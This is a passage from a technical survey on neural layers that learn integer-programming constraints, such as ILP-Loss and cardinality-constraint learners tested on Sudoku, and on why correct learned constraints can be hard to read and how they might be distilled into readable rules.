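Paulus and colleagues tested whether the layer could learn random hidden constraints on 16 variables from 1,600 examples, each consisting of a list of costs and the best solution. With eight hidden constraints and yes/no variables, a model with eight learnable constraints found the exact solution in 46.5% of test cases, and a model with 32 found it in 77.7%. Extra constraints can therefore improve accuracy, but they give a reader more to read. Paulus and colleagues also note that more than one set of constraints may explain the data perfectly,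 so correct solutions do not show that a model has found the hidden constraints.

In another test, the model read sentences describing ten items and had to pack the most valuable load. The learned weights were mostly close to the true ones, so the constraint had a clear meaning. But the researchers had specified most of it in advance: a single constraint, the true weight limit, and the range of the item weights.

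CombOptNet's main practical weakness is that training is slow, because it has to solve an integer program for every training example. The constraints also change during training, and some of the intermediate programs may be very hard to solve.

### ILP-Loss: constraints as classifiers

*A Solver-Free Framework for Scalable Learning in Neural ILP Architectures* (Nandwani, Ranjan and colleagues, 2022) removed the solver from training. Its method, ILP-Loss, treats each constraint as a linear classifier that, like a threshold unit, divides all possible points into two sides, here allowed and forbidden. The correct solution must be on the allowed side of every constraint, while a wrong answer only has to be on the forbidden side of one.

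Some wrong answers satisfy all the constraints but cost more than the correct solution. To rule them out, the method adds a constraint for each training example that the cost must not exceed that of the correct solution. The hiker wants high value instead of low cost, so the added constraint is 11a + 7b + 6c ≥ 13. Only choosing B and C together satisfies both this and the weight limit. Learning the costs then means learning one more constraint.

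Let dᵢ(z) be the distance of a point z from the boundary of constraint i, counted as positive on the allowed side and negative on the forbidden side. Write y for the correct solution, n for a wrong point and μ for a small safety margin, which was 0.01 in the experiments. Training minimises a weighted combination of three quantities:

- **Positive loss:** the average of max(0, μ − dᵢ(y)) over all the constraints except the added cost constraint. It is zero when the correct solution satisfies each of them with the margin to spare.
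- **Negative loss:** the sum of wᵢ · max(0, μ + dᵢ(n)) over all constraints, including the cost constraint, averaged over the wrong points. A constraint contributes nothing if it rejects the point by at least the margin.
- **Covariance loss:** the sum of the cosine similarities between all pairs of constraints. It is high when many constraints point in similar directions, so minimising it discourages duplicates.

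The weights wᵢ determine how strongly training pushes each constraint to reject a given wrong point. They are proportional to exp(−dᵢ(n)/τ) and add up to 1, where τ is a temperature that falls during training. Suppose a wrong point lies 0.2 inside one constraint and 0.5 outside a second, so the second already rejects it. At a temperature of 1, the first constraint still has a weight of 33%, so training pushes it to reject the point too. At a temperature of 0.1, the second constraint has 99.9% of the weight, and the first can be trained to reject other points.

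A high temperature makes sense at the start, when the constraints are almost random and it is too early to assign each wrong point to just one of them. Nandwani and colleagues also want several constraints to reject the same point, which makes the set of constraints more robust. However, encouraging this overlap does not push training toward one constraint per rule.

The training data contain only correct solutions, so the method has to generate wrong points. It has four sources:

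- **Neighbours of the correct solution.** For 9×9 Sudoku, the method changes each of the 729 variables in turn, then adds equal numbers of random changes to two, three and four variables. One change can delete a digit or put a second digit in a cell, and four can swap the digits of two cells. All 2,916 neighbours break the rules, because any two solved grids differ in at least eight variables.
- **Points near the current boundaries.** The method finds the point on a constraint's boundary that is closest to the correct solution, then rounds each coordinate up or down at random. A value of 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%.
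- **Solutions to other training examples.** Another solved grid obeys the rules of Sudoku but does not fit this puzzle's hints, so only the cost constraint should reject it.
- **The solver's current wrong answer.** This source is optional, and the Sudoku experiments did not use it.

ILP-Loss learns an equation as two inequalities with a small gap between them, the same form as the job-applicant constraint 1.5 ≤ 2.1·a + 1.9·b + 2.0·c ≤ 2.5.

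### Results on Sudoku and random constraints

Nandwani and colleagues trained each model for up to 12 hours on 10,000 puzzles and tested it on 1,000. The table gives the percentage of boards each model solved completely. The recurrent relational network is an ordinary neural network that has built-in information about which cells share a row, column or block.

| | Digits, 4×4 | Digits, 6×6 | Digits, 9×9 | Images, 4×4 | Images, 6×6 | Images, 9×9 |
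|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILP-Loss | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.3 |
| Recurrent relational network | 100.0 | 99.1 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 71.1 |
| SATNet | 100.0 | 96.8 | 28.5 | 98.0 | 80.8 | 17.8 |
| CombOptNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CombOptNet ran out of time even on 4×4 boards, while ILP-Loss needed 52 minutes for 9×9 boards with digits and 92 minutes for those with images. SATNet's 28.5% is far below the 98.3% its developers reported, but the puzzles were different. On the visual puzzles published with SATNet, which Nandwani and colleagues believe are easier, SATNet solved 71.0% and ILP-Loss solved 98.3%.

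Solving all 1,000 test puzzles is strong evidence that the learned constraints are right, but it does not prove that they are equivalent to the rules of Sudoku. They might allow some invalid grids that never came up as answers. A solver could check this without anyone reading the constraints. For each of the 324 true equations, it would find the largest and smallest possible sums of the nine variables under the learned constraints. If both are always 1, every grid that the learned constraints allow is a valid Sudoku. A similar check in the other direction would show whether they allow every valid grid. Williams uses the same kind of second integer program to prove that a puzzle has only one solution. Nandwani and colleagues report only accuracy and training time, and such checks could be slow on a program of this size.

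Neural ILP models can also fail to learn constraints accurately. The next table shows Nandwani and colleagues' comparison on random constraints, with twice as many learnable constraints as hidden ones. The figures are percentages of test cases in which the model found the exact solution.

| Hidden constraints | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CombOptNet, variables 0 or 1 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 84.3 | 63.4 |
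| ILP-Loss, variables 0 or 1 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 87.8 |
| CombOptNet, variables from −5 to 5 | 89.3 | 74.8 | 34.3 | 2.0 |
| ILP-Loss, variables from −5 to 5 | 96.6 | 86.3 | 74.0 | 41.5 |

Sixteen yes/no variables have 65,536 possible combinations, while sixteen variables with eleven values each have about 46 quadrillion. With 1,600 training examples, the larger range leaves many more places where a learned boundary can be slightly wrong. With eight constraints and eleven values per variable, ILP-Loss got only 41.5% of the answers right. Even readable rules extracted from such a model would be of little use to someone who wants the ground-truth rules.

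Avoiding the solver does not always help either. In a task that required matching points between two photographs, such as the left wing of an aeroplane in each, plain ILP-Loss matched 76.2% of points correctly with seven points per image, while CombOptNet matched 76.9%. Adding the solver's wrong answers to ILP-Loss raised its score to 78.6%, because these are errors the current constraints actually produce.

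### What ILP-Loss learned for 9×9 Sudoku

Nandwani and colleagues set the number of learnable equations to (n + 1)/2 for n variables, which gives 365 for a 9×9 board.

| | Hand-written | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | 324 | 365 |
| Variables per equation | 9 | up to 729 |
| Coefficients | 2,916, all equal to 1 | up to 266,085 real numbers |

The number 365 is a design choice, so it doesn't measure how many rules Sudoku has. It is also more than necessary. According to *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, only 249 of the 324 hand-written equations are independent, and the other 75 follow from them.

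A hand-written equation contains nine variables, and a reader can see that they all concern, for example, the digit 4 in the first row. A learned equation can have a different decimal coefficient for every digit in every cell, because training starts from random numbers and none of the losses favors zeros or whole numbers. A copy of the 365 learned equations would have perfect fidelity but be about as readable as the weights of an ordinary network.

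Nandwani and colleagues acknowledge that the learned constraints may be uninterpretable even when the true ones are interpretable, and that solving 9×9 puzzles with the learned constraints can be slow. When they monitored accuracy during training, they gave the solver the correct solutions as hints, because solving the puzzles from scratch would have delayed training. They suggest that distilling the constraints into a readable form might solve both problems, but leave this to future work.

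The learned program is also limited to one board size. The rule "every row, column and block contains each digit once" applies to both 4×4 and 9×9 boards, but 365 equations over 729 variables cannot be applied to a 4×4 board, which has only 64 variables. A distilled rule would need to refer to rows and digits in general to apply to other sizes.

### Later optimisation layers

Nobody appears to have published a distillation of ILP-Loss's constraints since then. Later work on optimisation layers has mostly tried to make training faster or more reliable. For example, Paulus and colleagues tested their method, *LPGD* (2024), by comparing ways of training a layer to learn 9×9 Sudoku as a linear program with variables between 0 and 1 and learnable A and b.

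Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization*, also learn A and b for 9×9 Sudoku with fractional variables. Their method approximates the gradients, and the training loss fell about as fast as with exact ones. On Sudoku, the general version of the method calculated gradients much faster than CvxpyLayer, a widely used optimisation layer. Zhao and colleagues evaluate the Sudoku layer by training loss and running time, so their results do not show whether its constraints are any easier to read.

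The systems that did recover readable Sudoku constraints restricted the form of the constraints before training, so they had no dense equations to distil. Even then, training may not recover every constraint. *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2023), an earlier paper on Defresne and colleagues' system, reports that some of the 810 "these two cells differ" constraints were missing after training, and that which ones were missing depended on the random starting weights. The missing constraints were redundant because they followed from the others. In a separate test on puzzles with several solutions, the researchers turned the learned costs into strict constraints that were accurate enough to list every solution of every test puzzle.

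## Why correct learned constraints can be unreadable

ILP-Loss learned 365 equations that solved every 9×9 Sudoku test puzzle but look nothing like the game's rules. This can happen even when training works perfectly, because many different sets of constraints have exactly the same solutions, and few of them resemble what a person would write.

### Four rules and one equation

Take a 2×2 grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Each variable is 1 for true or 0 for false, and exactly one variable in each row and each column must be true. The written rules are

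a + b = 1, c + d = 1, a + c = 1, b + d = 1.

Only two grids obey them: either a and d are true, or b and c are. Now compare a single equation:

0.7a + 0.4b + 0.6c + 0.3d = 1.

The table gives its left-hand side for all 16 assignments.

| | c and d false | only c true | only d true | c and d true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b false | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| only a true | 0.7 | 1.3 | **1.0** | 1.6 |
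| only b true | 0.4 | **1.0** | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| a and b true | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The sum is 1 only for the two correct grids. A model with this equation would solve every 2×2 puzzle, but a reader would find no rows or columns in it.

### Rescaling, mixing and merging

The equation is a weighted sum of the written rules, with weights of 0.3 for the top row, 0.2 for the bottom row, 0.4 for the left column and 0.1 for the right column. For example, a is in the top row and the left column, so its coefficient is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

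Some kinds of mixing leave the solutions unchanged, such as multiplying an equation by any number except 0 or adding a multiple of one equation to another. In matrix form, if the rules are Ax = b and M is any invertible square matrix, then MAx = Mb has the same solutions, because multiplying by the inverse of M restores the original rules. Sudoku has 249 independent equations, so M has 62,001 entries. If they are random numbers, the new equations are almost certain to be correct and dense.

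Merging the four rules into a single equation adds solutions if fractions are allowed. For example, a = 1, b = 0.75 and c = d = 0 satisfies the equation but breaks the top-row rule. Geometrically, the four rules describe the line segment between the two correct grids, while the equation describes a three-dimensional slice through the four-dimensional cube of possible values. The slice contains the segment and many other points, but no other corner of the cube. Since only corners count as grids, the rules and the equation have the same grids as solutions.

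The 324 equations of Sudoku can also be merged into one by numbering them from 0 to 323, multiplying equation k by 10ᵏ, and adding them up. The nine variables in each equation add up to between 0 and 9, so each equation is off by between −1 and 8. If the merged equation holds, these errors, multiplied by their powers of 10, add up to 0. Every term except the first is a multiple of 10, so the first error must be one too, and the only multiple of 10 between −1 and 8 is 0. Dividing by 10 and repeating the argument shows that all the errors are 0.

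The right-hand side of the merged equation is a row of 324 ones. Each variable appears in four of the original equations, so its coefficient has four 1s and all its other digits are zeros. A patient reader could still recover the rules, because each digit position corresponds to one of them, but multiplying the equation by an arbitrary large number would hide the pattern. A neural network could not store these coefficients, since the usual number formats keep only about 7 or 16 significant digits, but it can still merge a few rules at a time.

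### The shortest system may be the hardest to read

Kaibel and Weltge (2013), in *Lower Bounds on the Sizes of Integer Programs Without Additional Variables*, asked how few linear constraints can describe a given set of solutions. A set of linear inequalities defines a region called a polyhedron, and each flat outer face, or facet, needs its own inequality. The relaxation complexity of a set X of whole-number points is the smallest number of facets of any polyhedron whose whole-number points are exactly those in X. The definition does not allow auxiliary variables, and Averkov, Hojny and Schymura (2021), in *Computational Aspects of Relaxation Complexity*, point out that it counts only inequalities, not equations.

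For 0/1 variables, Robert Jeroslow had already defined a similar number, the index, in 1975. It is the smallest number of inequalities needed to separate X from all other 0/1 assignments.

The index of the 2×2 example is 2. One inequality is not enough, because the two correct grids together contain each variable once, and so do the wrong grids "a and b" and "c and d". Any weighted sum therefore has the same total over the first pair as over the second. If both correct grids reach some minimum, the two wrong ones cannot both fall below it. Two inequalities are enough, for instance

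0.95 ≤ 0.7a + 0.4b + 0.6c + 0.3d ≤ 1.05.

The unreadable description is thus as short as possible, while the four written rules take eight inequalities.

Even the rule "every variable is 0 or 1" has a shorter and stranger form. For three whole-number variables, the usual version takes six inequalities, 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for each variable. Kaibel and Weltge's version takes four:

- x₁ ≤ 1 + x₂/4 + x₃/8
- x₂ ≤ 1 + x₃/8
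- x₃ ≤ 1
- x₁ + x₂/4 + x₃/8 ≥ 0

Provably, d variables always need exactly d + 1 inequalities. The 729 variables of Sudoku therefore need 730 instead of 1,458, but a reader would have to work through the whole list to learn that x₁ cannot be 2.

For d variables that can take any whole-number values, the rule "at most one variable is 1 and the rest are 0" normally takes d + 1 inequalities. *The relaxation complexity of the standard simplex is logarithmic* (Averkov, Keil and Weltge, 2026) shows that the minimum grows only with the logarithm of d. For 728 variables, the paper's construction needs at most 36 inequalities instead of 729. It relies on irrational coefficients. For example, the only whole-number solution of y₁ + √2·y₂ = 0 is y₁ = y₂ = 0, so this one equation can replace the two equations y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0. Any system with fewer than d + 1 inequalities must use irrational coefficients,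 so a computer could not store it exactly.

Other rules are short in words but have no short linear form. Jeroslow proved that "an even number of these ten variables are true" takes 512 inequalities, one for each assignment with an odd number of true variables. It takes this many because no inequality can exclude two odd assignments without also excluding an even one. Any two odd assignments differ on some variable, and swapping its values between them makes both even. The swap doesn't change the pair's total for any weighted sum, so if both odd assignments exceed a limit, at least one of the even ones does too.

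Adding an auxiliary whole number k reduces the rule to one equation, x₁ + … + x₁₀ = 2k. Without such a variable, even a perfect learner would have to give the reader hundreds of constraints.

### Redundant rules and the sparsest system

A learned system can also contain constraints that follow from the others. In the 2×2 grid, adding the two row rules and subtracting the left-column rule gives the right-column rule, so any one of the four can be removed. A model could also include consequences such as a + b + c + d = 2 or a = d. ILP-Loss had 116 more equations than Sudoku's 249 independent ones, so it could have included many such redundant constraints.

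One remedy is to look for the equivalent system with the fewest non-zero coefficients. For systems that differ only by rescaling and mixing, this is the matrix sparsification problem. McCormick showed that deciding whether a system exists with at most a given number of non-zero coefficients is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In *Matrix sparsification and the sparse null space problem*, Gottlieb and Neylon (2010) prove that approximating the minimum is also hard. No fast algorithm can always come within a factor of about 2 to the power √(log n) of the minimum, where n is the size of the problem, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial time.

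Ordinary elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, offers a much weaker guarantee. For 249 independent equations in 729 variables, it leaves at most 481 non-zero coefficients in each equation, or 119,769 in total. A set of 249 hand-written Sudoku rules has 2,241. The hardness results concern the worst case, and Sudoku's regular structure may make the problem much easier.

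A sparsest system may also not be the one a person would write. In the 2×2 grid, six two-variable equations hold, one for each pair of variables: the four written rules, plus a = d and b = c. Any three that together link all four variables determine the solutions. There are 16 such systems, each with six non-zero coefficients, and only four of them consist entirely of written rules. One of the others is "a = d, b = c and a + b = 1", which reads as a pattern of opposite corners rather than as rules about rows and columns.

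### What training leaves open

ILP-Loss would give no reason to reject the single equation. Suppose the model stores it as two inequalities with bounds of 0.98 and 1.02. The correct grids then lie about 0.019 inside the boundaries and the nearest wrong ones about 0.076 outside. Both distances exceed the required margin of 0.01, so the positive and negative losses vanish as the temperature falls towards zero, as they would for the written rules.

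The covariance loss does not help either. Nandwani and colleagues write each equation as two inequalities that point in opposite directions. In a model with only equations, these directions cancel, so the loss is the same for every system with the same number of equations.

The margin also lets the coefficients vary. With bounds of 0.95 and 1.05, the coefficients 0.71, 0.38, 0.61 and 0.30 work just as well as the originals. The sums for the correct grids are then 1.01 and 0.99, so the new constraint is no longer an exact mixture of the written rules, and algebra alone cannot undo the mixing. The extra digits come from the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, and contain no information about the grid.

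The choice of wrong examples matters too. Suppose training uses only wrong grids that differ from a correct one in a single variable. Each has one or three true variables, so the constraint a + b + c + d = 2 rejects them all. This constraint is easy to read, but it also accepts four wrong grids, such as the one where only a and b are true.

ILP-Loss guards against this by also making larger changes, but it tries only 729 of the 265,356 ways to change two variables in each solved 9×9 grid. Over thousands of grids, most kinds of small error will probably come up. But no training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of the 2⁷²⁹ possible assignments, and where there are no examples, the position of a boundary is partly arbitrary.

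Finally, a model of fixed size stores every instance of a rule separately. In a k×k Sudoku, four rules become 4k² equations over k³ variables, or 1,024 equations over 4,096 variables for a 16×16 board. Even a perfect extraction from a 9×9 model would therefore produce 324 equations, and a reader would still have to recognize them as instances of the four rules.

### Distilling the rules in four steps

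Turning learned constraints into written rules would require four steps, all of which are easy for the 2×2 grid:

1. **Recover the feasible set.** Testing all 16 assignments gives two solutions, "a and d" and "b and c".
2. **Search for simple constraints that every solution satisfies.** Suppose the search covers constraints of the form "exactly one of these variables is true". There are 15 possible groups of variables. A suitable group must contain exactly one of a and d and exactly one of b and c, which leaves {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. These are the four written rules.
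3. **Prove equivalence.** The first two rules found say that b and c both equal 1 − a, and the third then makes d equal to a. Setting a to 1 or 0 gives the two known solutions and no others.
4. **Generalise.** If the program knows that a is in row 1 and column 1, and so on, it can replace the four rules with "every row and every column contains exactly one true variable".

The last step is a guess because different rules can fit the same grid. "Neighbouring cells differ" and "exactly one per row and column" describe the 2×2 grid equally well, but on a 3×3 grid the first allows two patterns and the second allows six. Determining which rule is right requires examples of another size or knowledge of the problem.

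The first step is infeasible with 729 variables, because there are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed Sudoku grids and listing them at a billion per second would take over 200,000 years. A sample has to replace the full list. A solver could generate one from the learned constraints, for example with the integer program that Williams uses to test whether a puzzle has a second solution. That program maximises the number of variables on which a new solution differs from a known one.

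The second step is then feasible, at least for someone who guesses the right form of constraint. A program would first look for pairs of variables that are never true together. In random solved grids, every pair that the rules allow appears in at least about one grid in 90, so a sample of 10,000 would be very unlikely to miss any. This leaves 10,206 forbidden pairs, with each variable excluding only 28 others. The program would then look for groups of nine variables that all exclude each other. There are exactly 324 of these, and they match the written equations. Without the forbidden pairs, the program would have to test every possible group of nine, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ groups.

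The same search would work on the solved grids in the training data, without a neural network. But rules found that way describe the data, and the third step is needed to show that they also describe the model.

That proof is the least certain step. Comparing the two systems with a solver would take 648 integer programs in one direction (two for each written equation) and 730 in the other (two for each learned equation). Even ordinary 9×9 puzzles, which have hints to narrow the search, can be slow to solve with the learned constraints, and these programs would have no hints. Solvers had already failed to verify SATNet's 9×9 formula after running for hours.

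No method can be fast in every case, because checking equivalence is at least as hard as satisfiability. Given any list of clauses, we can add a new variable s to each clause, so that making s true satisfies it, and require every other variable to be true whenever s is. Linear inequalities can express these conditions. Setting every variable to true is always a solution, and it is the only one exactly when the original clauses have no solution. A fast test of whether this system is equivalent to "every variable is true" would therefore solve satisfiability. A single assignment on which two systems disagree refutes equivalence, so the problem is co-NP-complete, like Wurm's problem of checking a rule against a network.

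### Sparsity penalties and rounding

A simpler proposal is to penalise non-zero coefficients during training and round the rest afterwards. This can work when the learned constraints are already close to the written ones. For example, dividing the job-applicant constraint 1.5 ≤ 2.1a + 1.9b + 2.0c ≤ 2.5 by 2 and rounding the coefficients gives 0.75 ≤ a + b + c ≤ 1.25, which means exactly one of the three. Gottlieb and Neylon identify conditions under which minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, a standard substitute for counting the non-zero ones, finds the sparsest system. The sparse variant of SATNet lost about half its entries on 4×4 Sudoku without becoming less accurate.

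Rounding is much less useful once the rules are mixed. Rounding the coefficients of the 2×2 equation to the nearest whole number gives a + c = 1, which is one of the written rules but on its own accepts eight grids, six of them wrong. Rounding to one tenth keeps the equation correct but doesn't make it more readable. Looking for smaller whole numbers gives 3a + 2b + 2c + d = 4, which is no more readable either. The results were worse for SATNet's clause matrix, where no cut-off produced clauses that solved a single test puzzle.

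Any linear inequality over yes/no variables can be rewritten exactly with whole-number coefficients, but those coefficients may be enormous. According to *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009), some inequalities with n variables need coefficients as large as 2 to a power of order n log n.

Small whole numbers do not guarantee readability either. Kilic, Sima and Bruck (2022), in *On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights*, study the rule that two binary numbers are equal. Written digit by digit, it is as simple as a rule can be: x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₂, and so on. A single equation can express it only with coefficients that grow exponentially with the number of digits. But a few equations with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 also suffice, and there can be fewer of them than digits. In their construction, two equations cover three digits:

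- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃
- x₁ − x₂ = y₁ − y₂

The second equation means that x₁ − y₁ equals x₂ − y₂. If this difference were 1 or −1, the first equation would require the third digits to differ by 2, which is impossible. All three digits must therefore match. For eight digits, four equations are enough. Rounding would not change these equations, but few readers would recognise that they mean "the two numbers are equal".

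A sparsity penalty can favour the wrong system. The single equation for the 2×2 grid has four non-zero coefficients, which is the minimum, because a variable that appeared nowhere could change without breaking any constraint. The three written rules have six in total. They have fewer per equation, so training with a sparsity penalty would be more likely to find them if the model also limited the number of variables in each equation.

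Training can also reduce a penalty on the size of the coefficients without making any of them zero. ILP-Loss measures distances from boundaries, and dividing a whole equation by 100 leaves those distances unchanged but cuts the penalty by a factor of 100. Keeping the length of each row of coefficients fixed during training prevents this.

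## Fixing the form of the constraints in advance

A more reliable way to get readable constraints is to allow only readable ones. In the 2×2 grid, infinitely many equations with 1 on the right-hand side fit both correct assignments. If every coefficient must be 0 or 1, only the four written rules remain: a + b = 1, c + d = 1, a + c = 1 and b + d = 1.

### Cardinality constraints

A cardinality constraint limits how many variables in a group can be true. *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* describes a system that learns only these constraints. Each has a coefficient of 0 or 1 for every variable, plus a lower and an upper bound on the total. Clauses fit this form too, since "x or y or not z" means that at least one of x, y and "not z" is true. The form suits Sudoku especially well, because 324 cardinality constraints replace thousands of clauses.

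The coefficients start as real numbers, as in ILP-Loss. Write v for the 0/1 values in a solved example, w for the coefficients of one constraint and b for its total. Training minimises the average over the examples of

(w·v − b)² + λ·‖w − w⁰‖² + t·Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ²).

The first term is the squared difference between the actual total and b. It is small only if the total hardly varies, so it favours constraints with tight bounds. Requiring only that the examples satisfy the constraint would not be enough, because 0 ≤ a + b ≤ 2 holds for every example and excludes nothing. The system sets the bounds after training, from the totals in the training data.

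The third term pushes each coefficient towards 0 or 1. The expression wᵢ − wᵢ² is 0 at those two values and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at one half. The term's weight t grows during training until every coefficient is 0 or 1. If t were large from the start, the coefficients could settle on a combination of 0s and 1s that fits the examples badly.

The second term keeps the constraints different from each other. The system trains many at once (2,000 for Sudoku), and they would otherwise tend to converge on the same few solutions. The term pulls each constraint towards its random starting point w⁰, with a strength set by λ. The researchers call this a trust-region penalty. In the 2×2 grid, a constraint that starts with coefficients 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 is closest to a + c = 1, while one that starts with 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 is closest to b + d = 1. With enough starting points, the system should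 find all four rules.

In 9×9 Sudoku, too, the 324 written rules are the only constraints of this form that fit perfectly with a total of 1. After the researchers removed redundant copies, the constraints the system had found were exactly these 324 rules.

They tested it on visual Sudoku, and the table gives the percentage of boards solved. Easy puzzles have 31 to 42 given digits and hard ones 17 to 34. The recurrent transformer is a neural network that learns no explicit constraints.

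| | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles | Trained on easy, tested on hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| No trust-region penalty | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Rounding after training instead of the whole-number penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent transformer | 91.0 | 65.8 | 21.3 |

The full method solved every board whose digits it had read correctly. The third row is further evidence against rounding the coefficients at the end. In that row, the constraints had the right form and the data were the same, but the rounded coefficients solved no boards.

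Some other learned constraints are just as readable. In one task, the output y had to be 1 if an odd number of 20 inputs were 1. The researchers gave the system 19 auxiliary variables, then simplified what it had learned to

x₁ + … + x₂₀ + y = 0 or 2 or 4 or … or 20.

This is the parity rule, and it is exactly right, but a person had to rewrite the auxiliary variables as a list of alternatives to get it into this form.

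The results were less clear when the system learned to plan a car's path across a 10×10 map. Write y₃₂ for "the path uses cell 32" and z₃₂ for "cell 32 contains an obstacle". One learned constraint was

y₃₂ + z₃₂ + z₁₁ + z₀₁ = 1.

Cells 11 and 01 never contained obstacles, so the last two terms are always 0. The researchers interpret the constraint as a ban on driving through an obstacle in cell 32. Taken literally, it also forces the path through cell 32 whenever the cell is free, so "at most 1" would make more sense. They say other constraints from this task were too complex to understand. Constraints with coefficients of 0 and 1 can therefore still be hard to read if the task has no short description in that form.

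The squared error also biases the system towards equations, so it can miss rules such as "x or y", where x + y may be 1 or 2. An auxiliary variable z can turn this rule into the equation x + y + z = 2, but the user has to decide in advance how many such variables to provide.

### A cost table for each pair of cells

Cardinality constraints can involve any number of variables but give all of them the same weight. In *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning*, Defresne, Barbe and Schiex instead used pairwise constraints, which can assign a different cost to every combination of two digits. A neural network receives the positions of two cells and produces a 9×9 table of costs. Sudoku has 3,240 pairs of cells, which makes 262,440 costs in total.

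The correct tables are easy to recognise. If two cells share a row, column or block, their table should have positive costs on the diagonal, where the digits are equal, and zeros elsewhere. For any other pair, the table should be all zeros. Training encourages these zeros by penalising the size of the costs.

The obvious way to learn the costs is to treat low-cost grids as probable and maximise the probability of the solved grids in the training data. But calculating the probability of one grid requires a sum over all 9⁸¹ ways to fill in the cells. The pseudo-likelihood avoids this by predicting one cell at a time from the other 80. If C(d) is the total cost of putting digit d in the cell, given the digits in the others, then

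P(d) = exp(−C(d)) / (exp(−C(1)) + … + exp(−C(9))).

The loss is the sum of −log P(correct digit) over all cells. Each prediction compares only nine digits, so training needs no solver.

With this loss alone, a model that has learned the row rules gains almost nothing from also learning the column and block rules. If repeating a digit in a row carries a penalty of 10, the right digit already has a probability of 99.96%, and learning the column rules could reduce the loss for this cell by at most 0.0004. The resulting model failed completely on the test puzzles, where most of a row is usually blank.

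A rule can vanish in this way even if the problem needs it. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, four true/false variables must satisfy three rules: a and b differ, at least one of b and c is true, and c and d differ. Without the middle rule, b and c could both be false. But in a complete example, a determines b and d determines c, so a model that has learned only the first and last rules predicts every variable perfectly, and training doesn't push it to learn the middle one.

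But if a is hidden and c is false, the model can predict b only by using the middle rule. This is why the system trains with a loss called E-NPLL, which ignores randomly chosen cells (the E stands for Emmental, a cheese with holes). With ten hidden cells, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the other eight cells in the row is hidden. The row then no longer rules out the hidden cell's digit, so the column and block costs matter.

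The number of hidden cells is not critical. In ten training runs for each setting, the model solved all the test puzzles in every run with 10 or 70 hidden cells, and in nine of ten runs with each of 20 and 50. But it never solved them all with no cells hidden or with all 80 hidden.

### Redundant rules

E-NPLL learned all 810 rules of the form "these two cells differ". At least 162 of them are redundant, and mathematicians conjecture that the remaining 648 are the minimum.

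The runs that missed some of these rules used a different loss, the hinge loss, which relies on a solver. The solver finds the grid with the lowest total cost under the current costs, and training adjusts those costs until that grid is the correct one. Redundant rules don't change which grids are allowed, so training can reach the correct grid without them, and the penalty on large costs favors dropping them. The model always kept more than 648 rules and still solved every test puzzle. Training took two to three days, compared with less than 15 minutes for E-NPLL.

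The longer list is more useful to a reader. Someone who sees all 810 rules can summarise them as "no repeats in any row, column or block". If a few pairs are missing, the reader has to work out whether the gaps are real exceptions. The gaps also make the rules harder to change. Removing the block rules from the full list leaves a correct puzzle with only row and column rules. But if a row rule is missing from the shorter list and followed partly from the block rules, removing the block rules would allow a repeat in that row.

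E-NPLL also learned the right rules from puzzles with several solutions. The training data contained at most five solutions for each puzzle, and training used one at a time. E-NPLL does not compare a solver's answer with that solution, so it avoids treating a different correct answer as a mistake. Once a threshold had turned the learned costs into prohibitions, a solver could list every solution of all 256 test puzzles. This is stronger evidence than finding one correct answer per puzzle, because a missing rule would probably have allowed extra solutions and a false rule would have excluded valid solutions.

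The 2025 follow-up by Defresne and colleagues applied the method to Futoshiki, a puzzle with no repeats in rows or columns and with "greater than" signs between some cells. On a 5×5 board, a cost table for "the first cell is greater than the second" must reject 15 of the 25 combinations. The network received the signs as part of its input and solved every test puzzle in nine of ten runs.

The follow-up also criticises cardinality constraints. Their coefficients can only be 0 or 1, so some rules need auxiliary variables. The number of possible constraints grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the user has to set a maximum in advance, along with several other training settings. The optimisation problem is also NP-hard in general, whereas E-NPLL's loss is convex in the costs, so every local minimum is a global one.

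These are fair objections, but they made little difference to accuracy on visual Sudoku. In the follow-up's own comparison, the cardinality method solved 92.2% to 94.4% of the boards after 4.7 hours of training, and E-NPLL solved 92.1% to 93.4% after 3.2 hours. Cardinality constraints are better suited to the parity task, because any two of its variables are uncorrelated and a pairwise learner without auxiliary variables would have nothing to learn.

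### Catalogues and questions

In constraint programming, a user states the constraints and a solver finds the solutions. Many people find it hard to state constraints correctly, so researchers have developed programs that work them out, a task called constraint acquisition. These programs choose from a list of readable constraints, so they have no weights to decode.

*Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) describes ModelSeeker, which needs only examples of solutions. ModelSeeker arranges each example as a matrix and checks which constraints from a large catalogue hold for particular groups of cells, such as rows or columns, in all the examples. It then ranks the candidates, and the user picks the right ones. For Sudoku, the constraint "all different" on the 27 rows, columns and blocks would replace the 810 pairwise rules. Of all the learners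 discussed here, ModelSeeker produces the output closest to what a person would write, but the problem must have a matrix layout.

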